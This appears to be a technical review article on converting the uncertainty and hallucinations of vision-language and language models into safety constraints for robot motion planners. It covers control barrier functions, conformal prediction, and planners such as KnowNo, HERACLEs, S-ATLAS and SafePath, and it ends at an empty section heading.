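# Turning the uncertainty and hallucinations of large models into safety constraints for robot motion planners

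## Model errors, confidence scores and motion-planning constraints

Robots increasingly perceive their surroundings partly through foundation models, which are large neural networks trained once on broad data and then reused for many tasks. A vision-language model (VLM) is a foundation model that relates images to text. It can name the objects in a camera image or pick out the one that a spoken instruction refers to. The survey *Toward General-Purpose Robots via Foundation Models* (Hu, Xie et al., 2023) describes a common arrangement in which such a model serves as a perception module alongside an ordinary motion planner and controller, and the parts are not trained together.

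The planner and controller accept only explicit mathematical constraints, such as staying half a metre from a point or outside a region. They cannot directly use a label like "probably a vase". The model may also hallucinate, which means that it presents as fact something that neither the input nor the world supports, such as an object that does not exist or a wrong label on one that does. If a VLM labels a kettle of boiling water as a vase, the planner will keep the distance suited to vases and will not detect the error.

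Several research groups have tried to close this gap by converting a measure of the model's unreliability, such as its confidence or its error rate on test data, into the kind of constraint the planner already uses. The resulting guarantee depends on what the planner can enforce and what the measure actually captures.

### What a planner can enforce

A planner describes the robot by a state $x$, which collects quantities such as position, orientation and velocity. The safe set contains the states that satisfy the safety requirement. Engineers usually write it with a function $h$ that is non-negative on the safe set and negative elsewhere:

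$$\mathcal{C} = \{x : h(x) \ge 0\}.$$

For a robot that must stay at least $d_{\min}$ from an obstacle, $h(x) = d(x) - d_{\min}$, where $d(x)$ is the distance to the obstacle.

Model predictive control (MPC) enforces such a requirement by planning ahead. Many times a second, the controller searches for the sequence of inputs whose trajectory over the next few seconds minimises an objective function, subject to the robot's dynamics and to $h(x_k) \ge 0$ at every future step $k$. It executes the first input, measures the new state and solves the problem again. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, September 2026), a survey of language models in control systems, lists several vehicles that combine a language model with MPC. In one, LanguageMPC, the language model's decisions adjust the parameters of the optimisation while MPC still computes the motion.

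When the robot does not know exactly where the obstacle is, an absolute constraint may be impossible to satisfy. A chance constraint asks for less. It limits the probability of a violation to a risk budget $\epsilon$:

$$P\big(h(x_k) < 0\big) \le \epsilon.$$

The budget has to be defined either for each step or for the whole trajectory. With a budget of 1% per step, the total over a 20-step trajectory can be as high as 20%.

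A control barrier function (CBF) works without looking ahead. Suppose the state changes as $\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)u$, where $u$ is the control input, $f$ describes how the state drifts on its own and $g$ how the input acts on it. The function $h$ is a CBF if at every state some available input satisfies

$$\nabla h(x)^\top \big(f(x) + g(x)u\big) \ge -\alpha\big(h(x)\big).$$

The left side is the rate at which $h$ changes. Because $\alpha$ is increasing and $\alpha(0) = 0$, $h$ can fall quickly while the robot is far from the boundary of the safe set, but cannot fall once the robot reaches it. If the controller is sufficiently smooth, a robot that starts inside the set and always satisfies the condition stays inside.

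A safety filter applies the condition to inputs that some other program proposes. At each instant it solves a small optimisation problem:

$$\min_{u}\ \|u - u_{\text{nom}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h(x)^\top \big(f(x) + g(x)u\big) \ge -\alpha\big(h(x)\big).$$

Here $u_{\text{nom}}$ is the nominal input, which comes from the planner or a learned policy. The objective is quadratic and the constraint is linear in $u$, so this is a quadratic program, which computers can solve fast enough for real-time control. For a robot that drives straight at a wall and must stop half a metre short of it, with $\alpha(h) = h$ per second, the condition limits speed in metres per second to the distance from the wall in metres minus 0.5. If the planner commands 1 m/s, the filter leaves the command unchanged at 2 metres, cuts it to 0.5 m/s at 1 metre, and brings the robot to rest at the half-metre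 line.

All of this holds for the $h$ that the filter receives. Whether that $h$ matches the room is a question about perception.

### Ambiguity, ignorance and hallucination

A model can be uncertain for two reasons. An instruction such as "bring me the cup" is ambiguous when two cups are on the table, and no amount of knowledge would resolve it. This is called aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from ignorance, as when a model has never seen a soldering iron, and more training data would help. Hu and colleagues note that in robots, epistemic uncertainty often appears as errors on out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the training data. Both kinds can be semantic, about what a thing is or means, while a conventional sensor model covers only where it is.

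Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give the standard way to separate the two. Imagine many versions $\theta$ of a model, all consistent with the training data. For an input $x$ (here a question or an image) and an answer $y$,

$$H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p(y|x,\theta)]\big) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p(y|x,\theta))\big] + I(y;\theta|x).$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The first term on the right is the average spread within each version, which represents ambiguity. The second term, the mutual information, measures how much the versions disagree, which represents ignorance. The formula is hard to use on a deployed model because only one version exists. Treating that version as the whole family sets the second term to zero and attributes all uncertainty to ambiguity. A robot might then ask the user a question, which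 is the right response to ambiguity, when its ignorance calls for looking something up or handing over control.

A model can hallucinate without showing any visible uncertainty. Better calibration (adjusting scores until stated confidence matches observed error rates) does not eliminate hallucinations. Lin and colleagues cite a 2024 theorem by Kalai and Vempala, which states that a language model that matches the statistics of its training text must invent some answers, at a rate that depends on how many facts occurred only once in that text.

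### How well confidence signals predict errors

Engineers can get a confidence score from a model in four main ways. They can ask it for a number, known as verbalised confidence. They can sample several answers and measure how far they agree, preferably after grouping answers that mean the same thing; the spread over these groups is called semantic entropy. If they have access to the model's output probabilities, they can average the probabilities it gave to each token, or word fragment, in its answer. With full access, they can train a small classifier, called a probe, on the network's internal activations. Closed commercial models often allow only the first two methods.

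The usual measure of such a signal is its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect signal gives 1.

Stated confidence detected errors poorly in two 2026 papers. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) tested small open models on degraded images. Token probabilities detected errors with an AUROC of up to 0.99, while the same model's stated confidence did no better than chance. *Bigger or Cheaper?* (2026) varied model size and numerical precision and found a similar gap in three settings. Stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.56, 0.61 and 0.69, against 0.95, 0.80 and 0.98 for token probability. The paper averaged token probabilities over the answer alone, so that the digits of the stated confidence would not affect the result.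 In the second setting, the model stated a readable confidence number only 64% of the time.

Token probability sometimes performs worse. In *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026), a three-billion-parameter VLM answered questions about medical images, and its mean token probability reached an AUROC of only 0.69. This fell to 0.63 when random parts of the image were hidden, and to 0.57 when the same amount was hidden from the regions most important to the model's answers. Token probability may also be less reliable for robots, because their cameras often see only part of the relevant object.

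The evidence for scores based on agreement between samples is less direct. *VLM-UQBench* (2026) found that semantic entropy was the best of the sampling-based scores for one seven-billion-parameter VLM on everyday photographs, but the task was to tell problematic inputs from clean ones, not to predict wrong answers. Lin and colleagues found no study in their corpus of 120 papers that checks whether a probe trained on factual questions can still judge actions in a long task. In their own experiments, language models worked over as many as 50 steps, and the models' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the current step number.

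A high AUROC shows that a score ranks answers well, but not that answers scored 0.9 are right 90% of the time. A score can have either property without the other. For example, a model that states 90% confidence on every question and is right nine times in ten is perfectly calibrated, but its score can't help identify the wrong answers. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* recounts a 2023 finding that the stated confidence of models tuned on human feedback can be better calibrated than estimates of their token probabilities. The difference between ranking and calibration partly explains why this finding and the 2026 results can both hold. None of these tests involved a moving robot.

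### Margins for errors of known size

Control engineers have long known what to do with an imprecise sensor. Suppose the robot estimates its distance to an obstacle as $\hat{d}$, and the estimate is wrong by at most $e$. The planner then enforces

$$\hat{d} \ge d_{\min} + e.$$

The true distance is at least $\hat{d} - e$, and therefore at least $d_{\min}$. The planner accounts for the uncertainty by adding $e$ to the minimum distance in its existing constraint.

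Long, Qian and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Barrier Functions with Memory for Robust Safe Navigation*, carried this over to CBFs. Their robot scans its surroundings with a laser and trains a neural network, as it drives, to approximate the distance to each obstacle. The network supplies an estimate $\tilde{h}$, which can be wrong by up to $e_h$ in value and by up to $e_{\nabla h}$ in its gradient (the direction in which distance grows). The robust condition assumes the worst on both counts:

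$$\nabla \tilde{h}(x)^\top \big(f(x)+g(x)u\big) - \|f(x)+g(x)u\|\, e_{\nabla h}(x) \ge -\alpha\big(\tilde{h}(x) - e_h(x)\big).$$

The value error shrinks the safe set, as the simple margin does. The gradient error adds a penalty that grows with speed, because a faster robot that misjudges the obstacle's direction loses more clearance in the same time. The penalty contains a norm of $u$, so the quadratic program becomes a second-order cone program, which is still convex and efficient to solve.

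The robust controller reached its goal in all eight simulated environments, while a controller that ignored the estimation error failed in three. However, the robust controller strayed further from the reference route in four of the five environments that both completed. Its guarantee depends on error bounds that someone else must supply and that tighten as the robot nears the boundary of the safe set. Long and colleagues left computing these bounds to future work. For the experiment, they approximated them from the network's measured errors against the true shapes. They averaged these errors over points on the obstacle's surface, but the theorem requires worst-case bounds.

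A measurement-robust CBF applies the same reasoning to errors in the robot's estimate of the state $x$. It again requires a known bound, here on the distance between the true state and the estimate. The designer calculates how far the terms of the CBF condition can shift within that bound and tightens the condition by that amount.

### Errors without a size

If the VLM fails to report a glass table, the planner has no $\hat{d}$ to which it can add a margin and no $h$ for the table, so the constraint is missing. If the VLM labels a kettle as a vase, the robot may know the kettle's position to the millimetre and still keep the 10 centimetres appropriate to a vase when it should keep 50. This error is in the choice of constraint and has no magnitude in metres. A designer could assume the worst possible label for every object, but the robot would then hardly move in a crowded kitchen.

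Du and Chan try to fit hallucination into control theory all the same. They write the parameters that a language model hands to a controller (target values, constraints, gains) as

$$\theta = \theta^* + \delta,$$

the ideal value plus an error $\delta$ that stands for hallucination. They assume that large errors are rare, $P(\|\delta\| > \varepsilon) \le \beta(\varepsilon)$ for some known function $\beta$, and that the control input changes at most in proportion to the parameters. Standard theory then applies. A well-designed loop that suffers a bounded disturbance deviates by a bounded amount, a property with the name of input-to-state stability. Du and Chan present this as a template for designers and not as a theorem.

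The same survey later concedes that no current method provides the uniform error bound that its stability argument takes as its main premise. It calls hallucination an "uncharacterized disturbance" because a language model stays confident when it is wrong, and its raw output probabilities don't reveal its true error rate. The survey ranks this as the most important open theoretical problem in the field. Such a bound may also be hard to define, since the template measures errors by their size $\|\delta\|$, and it is unclear what that size would be for a wrong label or an omission.

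Du and Chan rely heavily on safety filters, which they say cap the effect of any model error regardless of its origin. This is true as long as the safe set comes from a source independent of the model, such as a laser scanner that detects the obstacle whatever the VLM calls it. But the survey also lists constraints among the things a language model may set. Once the model helps to define $h$, its errors enter the filter, which will then enforce the wrong safe set.

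### Why a confidence threshold does not bound risk

Accepting a model's output only when its confidence exceeds a threshold, such as 0.9, and stopping or asking otherwise does not guarantee a low error rate among the accepted outputs. Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, gives the counterexample of a model that hallucinates 10% of the time and assigns the same confidence to good and bad outputs. Any threshold then accepts either every output or none. If it accepts every output, 10% of what the user sees is wrong, which exceeds a risk budget of 5%.

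Mohandas's further claim that the failure occurs despite perfect calibration goes a little too far. A calibrated score would be 0.9 throughout, so a threshold of 0.95 would correctly reject every output. If scores are calibrated for the cases the robot will meet, a threshold does limit the average error rate among accepted outputs. Raw scores aren't guaranteed to be calibrated in this way, so someone has to measure how often outputs above the threshold are wrong, even when the AUROC is good.

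Mohandas's own method, chance-constrained inference, measures while the system runs. For one fixed input it samples answers repeatedly, passes each to an automatic checker, and tracks the observed rate of violations $\hat{R}_n$ after $n$ samples, together with a radius of uncertainty:

$$r_n = \sqrt{\frac{\log\big(2\log_2(2n)/\delta\big)}{2n}}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the permitted probability that the bound fails, set to 5% in the experiments. When $\hat{R}_n + r_n$ is at or below the risk budget, the procedure declares the input feasible and returns the next answer. When $\hat{R}_n - r_n$ exceeds the budget, it declares the input infeasible. If neither happens within a fixed number of samples, it abstains. The radius is valid for all $n$ simultaneously, so stopping early does not invalidate the guarantee.

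The tests were small and used a lenient budget of 40%. The procedure accepted all the easy questions after an average of 9.3 samples, accepted half of the medium ones, and rejected all the hard ones after an average of 6.1. The 9.3 average is odd because the printed formula, with the natural logarithm, needs 17 samples to certify a 40% budget even if every answer is clean. At a budget of 1%, closer to what a robot near people would need, the formula requires roughly 32,000 clean samples for a single input, which no robot could collect while moving. The method also depends on the checker and on the samples being independent. Still, it expresses the goal in the terms a planner uses, as a limit on the probability of violation.

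### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction does the measurement once, before deployment, and uses the result for all later inputs. It turns any model's scores into prediction sets, which are groups of answers that contain the true one at a chosen rate. The method assumes nothing about how the model works or how reliable its scores are, but it needs a calibration set of cases with known right answers.

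The designer first chooses a nonconformity score, a number that is large when the model's output fits the true answer badly. For labels, one minus the probability that the model gave to the true label will do. Suppose that an engineer photographs 19 household objects, runs the VLM on them and sorts the resulting scores (the figures are invented):

0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.21, 0.25, 0.30, 0.34, 0.41, 0.48, 0.55, 0.63, **0.72**, 0.91.

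With $n$ calibration cases and a permitted miss rate $\alpha$ (unrelated to the $\alpha$ of the barrier condition), the threshold is the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest score. For 19 calibration cases and a 90% target, the rank is $20 \times 0.9 = 18$, and the 18th smallest score is 0.72. When the robot meets a new object, the prediction set includes every label with a score of at most 0.72, which corresponds to a probability of at least 0.28. If the VLM gives "vase" 0.55, "kettle" 0.30 and "bowl" 0.10, the set is {vase, kettle}. A planner can then keep the larger of the two distances.

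The 90% guarantee assumes exchangeability: the calibration cases and the new case come from the same source, so no ordering of the 20 is more likely than another. The score of the new object's true label is then equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks. It exceeds the threshold only at rank 19 or 20, so the set contains the true label in at least 18 cases out of 20, a rate called the coverage. The guarantee still holds for a poor model, but the sets are large, which makes the robot more cautious. With only 19 calibration cases, a 99% target calls for the 20th smallest score, which does not exist, so the set must include every label. Avoiding this requires at least 99 calibration cases.

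The same procedure produces margins. Let the nonconformity score be the amount by which the robot overestimated a distance, $\hat{d} - d$, and let $q$ be the threshold from the calibration set. The constraint $\hat{d} \ge d_{\min} + q$ has the same form as the classical margin, with $q$ in place of $e$. The classical argument needed a bound that never fails, but $q$ comes from data and holds with 90% probability, which makes this a chance constraint.

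The coverage is an average over objects, so it can hide a high error rate on one kind of object. If nine objects in ten are mugs with 95% coverage and the tenth is a knife with 45%, the overall rate is 90%, but the robot is wrong about more than half of the knives. The coverage is also an average over the calibration sets that the engineer might have collected. With 19 cases and a 90% target, there is about an 8% chance that the set actually collected gives a true coverage below 80%. Du and Chan see conformal prediction as the most direct route to the probabilistic error bound that their template needs, but an average rate is weaker than the uniform bound they want.

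Exchangeability is the assumption most likely to fail on a robot. Successive camera frames resemble one another, the robot's own movements determine what it sees next, and the kitchen it works in may contain objects that the calibration kitchen lacked. Lin and colleagues point out that standard conformal methods do not cover sequences whose steps depend on earlier ones. KnowNo, a planner that asks for help when unsure, and its successors respond to this problem by calibrating on whole task sequences. The mapping system CoSMO handles new categories of object by continuing to calibrate during operation.

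The missed glass table needs separate treatment because a set of labels exists only for a detected object. 90% coverage over the objects that a VLM reported does not apply to those it missed. To account for missed objects, an engineer has to either score whole scenes, so that an omission counts as an error with a measurable rate, or make the robot avoid places where its predictions are unreliable. UNISafe does the latter by treating such states as unsafe.

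## KnowNo and its successors: planners that stop, replan or ask when unsure

The simplest way for a robot to use a prediction set is to count its answers. If the set contains one answer, the robot acts on it, and if it contains several, the robot asks a person. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) built this rule into KnowNo, a planner that uses a large language model to choose a robot's next step, in *Robots That Ask For Help*. HERACLEs, S-ATLAS and SafePath later adapted its design.

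In KnowNo's main example, a person tells a kitchen robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. The instruction doesn't specify which one, and the metal bowl could damage the microwave or start a fire. The robot should ask which bowl the person means, but a language model can write an equally fluent plan for either.

### Turning a plan into a multiple-choice question

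A language model assigns a probability to each token it writes, but the product of these probabilities is a poor score for a proposed step. Long sentences score lower than short ones because their product has more factors. The model also splits its probability between different wordings of the same step, such as "open the top drawer and put the sponge in it" and "put the sponge in the top drawer by first opening it".

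KnowNo avoids both problems with a multiple-choice question. The model receives the instruction, a text description of the scene and a few worked examples, and writes four candidate steps with different meanings, labelled A to D. KnowNo adds option E, "an option not listed here". The model then picks a letter from the full list. KnowNo uses the model's probabilities for the five letters as scores, and conformal prediction sets the threshold an option must reach to enter the prediction set.

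Suppose the threshold is 0.28 (the figures are invented). If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.50 and the metal bowl 0.35, both stay in the set and the robot asks which one the person wants. If the model gives one bowl 0.80, only that bowl stays in the set and the robot puts it in the microwave without asking, even if it is the metal one. Conformal prediction limits how often this mistake happens, but KnowNo cannot detect it when it does.

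When the robot asks, the person picks the correct option from the set, or halts the robot if the correct option is missing. If the correct option is E, the person says what the robot should do. If the person always answers correctly, the robot can fail only when the set omits the correct option, so guaranteeing 90% coverage also guarantees that the robot chooses correctly in at least 90% of new scenarios.

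Ren and colleagues guard against an unlucky calibration set by calibrating more strictly than the target requires. If $n$ is the number of calibration cases and $\hat{\alpha}$ the miss rate used to set the threshold, then with probability $1-\delta$ the true coverage is at least

$$\text{Beta}^{-1}_{n+1-v,\,v}(\delta), \qquad v = \lfloor (n+1)\hat{\alpha} \rfloor,$$

where $\text{Beta}^{-1}(\delta)$ is the value that a Beta-distributed quantity falls below with probability $\delta$. They use 400 cases and $\delta = 0.01$. For a target of 85%, the formula requires calibrating for about 89%. The extra four points buy 99% confidence that the set actually collected is good enough. Labelling 400 cases took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for tasks with several steps.

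### Calibrating on whole tasks

Most household jobs take several steps that depend on one another, so calibrating individual steps does not by itself give a guarantee for the whole task. Adding up the errors permitted at each step would give one, but it is overly conservative. To keep the total error within 25% over five steps, each step would need 95% coverage.

KnowNo treats a whole task as a single calibration case. Its score is the lowest score that the model gave to any of the correct steps:

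$$\hat{f}(\bar{x})_{\bar{y}} = \min_{t}\ \hat{f}(x^t)_{y^t}.$$

Here $x^t$ is the model's input at step $t$, $y^t$ is the correct option, and the bars denote the full sequences. If the model assigns confidences of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7 to the correct options in a three-step task, the task's score is 0.4. The calibration tasks are independent even though the steps within them aren't, so the usual procedure yields a threshold that a new task's correct sequence will meet at the chosen rate.

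A robot in the middle of a task cannot know the scores of later steps, but it doesn't need them if a sequence's score is the minimum of its step scores. That minimum clears the threshold exactly when every step does, so the robot can apply the same threshold to each step as it arrives and accept the same sequences it would if it knew all the scores in advance. An average would not allow this, since a high score on a later step could make up for a low score on an earlier one.

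The calibration sequences contain only the inputs the model receives when all earlier steps were correct, so a wrong step would take the robot into situations the calibration never covered. The bound still holds because, as long as the set contains the correct step, the robot takes it, either alone or with help, and stays in situations the calibration covers. The first time the set omits the correct step, the task counts as a failure, so later steps don't affect the bound.

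Longer tasks cost more questions. Each additional step can only lower a task's score, so the threshold falls and the sets grow.

Some steps have more than one right answer. If the user wants a soda, either the Coke or the Sprite on the table will do. Calibration then uses the acceptable option with the highest score. The person who answers the robot's question must also choose the highest-scoring acceptable option, even if they prefer another. Otherwise, a task with several steps may depart from the sequence that the calibration assumed.

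### How often the robots succeeded and asked

Ren and colleagues first tested KnowNo on a simulated arm that moved coloured blocks and bowls around a table. The instructions were vague about an object's name, a number ("a few blocks") or a position. For example, the simulated user might ask for a block next to a bowl without saying which side they preferred. Over 200 trials per setting, KnowNo came closest overall to the 85% target.

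The main alternative, Simple Set, treats the model's probabilities as accurate and adds options in order of score until their total reaches the target. It missed the target by more as the instructions became vaguer. Another method asked the model to write out its own prediction set and performed worst, consistent with the poor results for stated confidence in other tests. An ensemble that varied the prompt 20 times and counted the answers did well at moderate targets, but it needed 20 times the computation. Sometimes none of the 20 runs produced the correct option. That option then scored zero, and asking more often could not recover it.

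Two of the three experiments with real robots compared KnowNo with Simple Set. In one, an arm sorted three toy food items to suit a simulated person's tastes, only some of which the model knew. In the other, a mobile robot in an office kitchen fetched, stored and threw away objects, following instructions that included the microwave request. The experimenters tuned Simple Set to match KnowNo's rate of correct plans in simulation, so that the two differed mainly in how often they asked for help.

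| Experiment | Method | Target | Correct plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food | KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting food | Simple Set | tuned | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting food | No help | none | 41% | 38% | never |
| Office kitchen | KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of trials |
| Office kitchen | Simple Set | tuned | 87% | 75% | 81% of trials |
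| Office kitchen | No help | none | 62% | 51% | never |

Ren and colleagues put the overall reduction in human help at 10–24%. The reduction was 14 percentage points in both of these comparisons on real robots, and the 24% figure comes from particular success levels in the simulation. The sorting robot still needed help at least once in 92% of its trials, compared with 100% for Simple Set.

The experimenters also replaced the original language model, PaLM-2L, with GPT-3.5, which tended to favour answer options labelled D and E, whatever they stood for. The rate of correct plans stayed at 87%, but the robot would have asked for help in 86% of cases. As the theory predicts, the user has to answer more questions when the model is poorer.

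### What the guarantee leaves out

In the kitchen trials, KnowNo chose a correct plan 87% of the time, which met the 85% target, but it completed the task only 76% of the time because the robot sometimes failed to carry out the step it had chosen. The theorem guarantees a task completion rate only on the assumption that the robot executes every chosen step successfully. It doesn't cover collisions, so KnowNo would not count an error if the robot picked the right bowl but knocked over a kettle on the way to the microwave. KnowNo calibrates on choices between sentences, so its guarantee contains no distance, speed or forbidden region that a controller could enforce.

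The theorem also assumes that the text description of the scene is complete and correct. If the object detector labels the metal bowl as plastic, the language model chooses between two plastic bowls, and its confidence in that choice does not account for the detector's mistake. Ren and colleagues leave perception errors to future work. They also assume that the person always answers correctly, which may be optimistic when the robot asks a question in two trials out of three.

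Calibration scenarios must also come from the same distribution as those the robot will meet. In the third hardware experiment, which used two arms, every instruction was ambiguous about which arm should act. KnowNo asked for help in 92% of cases and produced correct plans in 84%, close to its target of 85%, because the calibration scenarios were equally ambiguous.

A robot can also meet a limit on its overall error rate while making errors much more often in the steps it takes without asking. In the kitchen trials, the plan was wrong 13% of the time and the robot acted without asking 33% of the time. If all the wrong plans came from trials in which it didn't ask, nearly 40% of its unaided choices were wrong. The true share is probably lower, because some failures occur when the robot asks, the person finds no correct option in the set, and the robot halts. The guarantee gives these harmless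 halts the same weight as dangerous errors, such as putting a metal bowl in the microwave.

### HERACLEs: uncertainty that changes the plan

KnowNo's uncertainty goes to a person. Wang, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Temporal Logic Planning using Large Language Models*, send it first to a second planner, which may have other work for the robot to do. Their system, HERACLEs, uses linear temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen and in what order. Each basic statement in the formula is a sub-task in ordinary English. In their example, $\pi_1$ is "deliver a drink to E", $\pi_2$ is "deliver an apple to E", $\pi_3$ is "deliver a pen to D", and the mission is

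$$\Diamond \pi_3 \wedge \big(\neg \pi_3\ \mathcal{U}\ (\pi_1 \vee \pi_2)\big).$$

The symbol $\Diamond$ means "eventually" and $\mathcal{U}$ means "until". The robot must eventually deliver the pen, but not until it has delivered either a drink or an apple.

A symbolic planner, which uses fixed rules and no neural network, converts the formula into a graph of mission stages and looks for a route to the final stage. It gives the language model one sub-task at a time and a list of sub-tasks that the robot must not complete in the meantime. The language model then selects actions one by one, such as going to a location or picking up an object. It chooses from a fixed list of everything the robot can do (17 actions in the experiments), so it cannot invent an action or an object. KnowNo's method of calibrating on whole tasks supplies the prediction sets.

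Suppose the sub-task is to deliver a drink and the prediction set contains both "go to location A" and "go to location D". The robot adds the sub-task to a list of those it is unsure about, and the symbolic planner looks for an alternative. The formula allows an apple instead, so the robot fetches the apple. It asks a person only if the formula allows no alternative. The size of the prediction set therefore constrains the planner, although it rules out a sub-task rather than a region of space.

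The robot uses the same list when it encounters a physical obstacle. In a simulated run, it had to deliver either of two cans of Coke. It mapped the room as it drove, found that it could not reach the first can, and received the second as its new sub-task without human help.

Wang and colleagues prove a success rate of at least $1-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the permitted miss rate. The proof requires KnowNo's assumptions and a symbolic planner that always finds a solution if one exists. They tested the claim on 111 delivery missions with two small open models, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B. Without help, the models planned correctly in 81% and 90% of missions, respectively. With help allowed, the rates rose to 93% and 91% for a 90% target, and to 97% and 98% for a 95% target. Each mission had its own fresh calibration set of only 20 sequences, so these results support the guarantee averaged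 over calibration sets, not the stricter one for a single fixed set.

HERACLEs asked for help far less often than KnowNo on the same missions. At the 90% target with Llama 2, its help rate was 9%, compared with 81% for KnowNo. With Llama 3, the rates were 20% and 67%. This is probably because the symbolic planner breaks a mission into pieces that a language model can handle. Wang and colleagues wrote one mission of four deliveries as four equivalent formulas, with different numbers of sub-tasks. Fewer sub-tasks left less of the work to the symbolic planner, and the help rate rose from 10% with four sub-tasks to 35% with three, 50% with two and 85% with one, at which point HERACLEs is essentially KnowNo.

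To get this benefit, the user has to write HERACLEs' mission as a formula, whereas KnowNo accepts a plain sentence. HERACLEs is also slow, because the language model scores every possible action separately. A complete plan took 14 seconds on average with GPT-3.5 and more than 70 seconds with the Llama models, which ran on local computers. These times are acceptable for fetching a can of Coke, but much too long for avoiding somebody who steps into the robot's path.

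### S-ATLAS: a team that tries again

If each of three robots can choose among 17 actions, the team has 4,913 joint choices at every step. Wang, He and Kantaros (2024), in *Safe Task Planning for Language-Instructed Multi-Robot Systems using Conformal Prediction*, avoid evaluating them all by having the robots choose in turn. In their planner, S-ATLAS, each robot's language model is given the choices already made and builds a separate prediction set for that robot, which takes 51 evaluations for the three robots. Each calibration case is the full sequence of all robots' decisions over the mission, and its score is again the lowest in the sequence. The user can also see from the separate sets which robot needs help.

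When a robot's set has more than one member, the team first shuffles the order in which the robots choose and restarts the step. It asks a person for help only after a fixed number of attempts. Wang and colleagues found that changing the order can change the size of the sets, even though it alters little in the prompt except which robot is choosing. They argue that the success guarantee still holds with these retries because the calibration missions also use varying orders.

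That argument requires an order picked at random, so it fails when the team keeps an order because the model looked certain under it. Suppose that in 20% of missions, one of two orders leads the model to a confident mistake, while the other produces a set of two actions that includes the right one. A random order then fails in 10% of missions, which meets a 90% target. A team that reshuffles whenever it sees two actions will always end up with the confident mistake in those missions, and so fails in 20%. The same objection applies to HERACLEs when it swaps an uncertain sub-task for one the model seems sure about, although its measured success rates reached their targets.

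### SafePath: filtering candidate trajectories

KnowNo and its relatives choose between named actions. *SafePath* (Doula, Mühlhäuser and Sanchez Guinea, 2025) applies the method to the trajectories of a self-driving car, which brings it closer to motion planning. KnowNo's rule of asking for help whenever more than one option remains works poorly for trajectories. Many slightly different paths through a junction are acceptable, so a prediction set of paths will rarely have just one member. In *SafePath*'s tests on driving scenes, KnowNo handed every decision to a human.

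SafePath works in three stages:

1. A language model reads a text description of the scene, including the predicted movements of other road users, and writes four candidate paths. Each consists of six points over the next three seconds.
2. A second language model answers a multiple-choice question about which path is best. Conformal prediction, with 5,000 calibration cases, turns its letter probabilities into a set of paths.
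3. If one path remains, the car follows it. If several remain and are similar enough, the car takes the one predicted to hit the fewest road users. If they differ too much, or if none remain, a human takes over.

With $C$ for the prediction set, $S_x$ for the safe paths in scene $x$ and $p_{\text{final}}$ for the path that the car finally follows, the two theorems are

$$P\big[\,C \cap S_x \neq \emptyset\,\big] \ge 1-\alpha \qquad \text{and} \qquad P\big[\,p_{\text{final}} \in S_x\,\big] \ge 1-\alpha.$$

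The first means that the set contains at least one safe path at the chosen rate, and the second means that the car ends up on one. A safe path here avoids collisions, obeys traffic rules and keeps its distance from others. This guarantee concerns the car's motion, unlike KnowNo's.

The first theorem can hold only if the first model has written at least one safe path, because filtering cannot add one. KnowNo covers this case with option E, but SafePath's question has no such option. The proof assumes that the recorded driving data contain only safe paths and treats the true path as always available to the prediction set. When Doula and colleagues measured coverage, they added the human driver's actual path to the candidates, but a car on the road would not have that path.

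The second theorem also assumes that similar paths are equally safe and that the human acts safely. The first of these assumptions is weak because the implementation measures similarity with Sentence-BERT, a model that turns sentences into vectors, and so compares the paths as text. Two lists of coordinates can be nearly identical as text even though only one of the paths clears a cyclist.

Even with the recorded path among the candidates, coverage was below the target at every setting. The set contained that path in 87% of scenes when the target was 90%, in 65% when it was 70%, and in 37% when it was 50%. Doula and colleagues regard this as reliable coverage. However, with 5,000 calibration cases, chance variation in the calibration set would shift coverage by only about one percentage point, so the test scenes were probably not exchangeable with the calibration scenes.

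The scores seem to have carried little information about safety. With GPT-4o as the second model and a target of 90%, the set kept an average of 4.82 out of five candidates (the four generated paths and the recorded one), yet it excluded the recorded path in 13% of scenes. Dropping the same number of candidates at random would have excluded it in fewer than 4%. Always following the highest-scoring path also led to collisions more often (0.41% or 0.47% of cases, depending on $\alpha$) than picking a path from the set at random (0.37%).

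SafePath's best collision rate was nevertheless low, averaging 0.13% over horizons of one to three seconds on nuScenes, a collection of recorded urban drives. DriveVLM, another planner based on a large model, had 0.27%, and GPT-Driver, which uses a language model without SafePath's last two stages, had 0.44%. The headline reduction of 70% is relative to GPT-Driver and falls to about 41% relative to the best earlier planner in the test, which had 0.22%. In a simple interactive simulator, SafePath succeeded in 98% of cases and GPT-Driver in 73%, over ten runs of 100 frames.

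Most of the improvement appears to come from the explicit collision check in the third stage. Adding only that check to the first stage lowered the rate from 0.44% to 0.20%. Doula and colleagues credit the conformal stage, at $\alpha = 0.3$, with the further drop to 0.13%, but their more detailed results list 0.20% for $\alpha = 0.3$ and 0.13% for $\alpha = 0.5$. If the detailed results are right, the conformal stage made no difference at $\alpha = 0.3$, and the best result came from $\alpha = 0.5$, which guarantees a safe path only half the time.

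None of these results involved a human. At $\alpha = 0.1$, raising the required similarity from 0.85 to 0.95 increased the share of decisions handed over from zero to 35%. The main tests used 0.85 so that the car would never hand over, and therefore did not test the fallback that the proof relies on. That choice also explains the claim that SafePath reduces planning uncertainty by 77%, which refers to the set shrinking from about 4.4 paths to one. Any planner that commits to a single path achieves the same reduction.

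### Fewer needless questions

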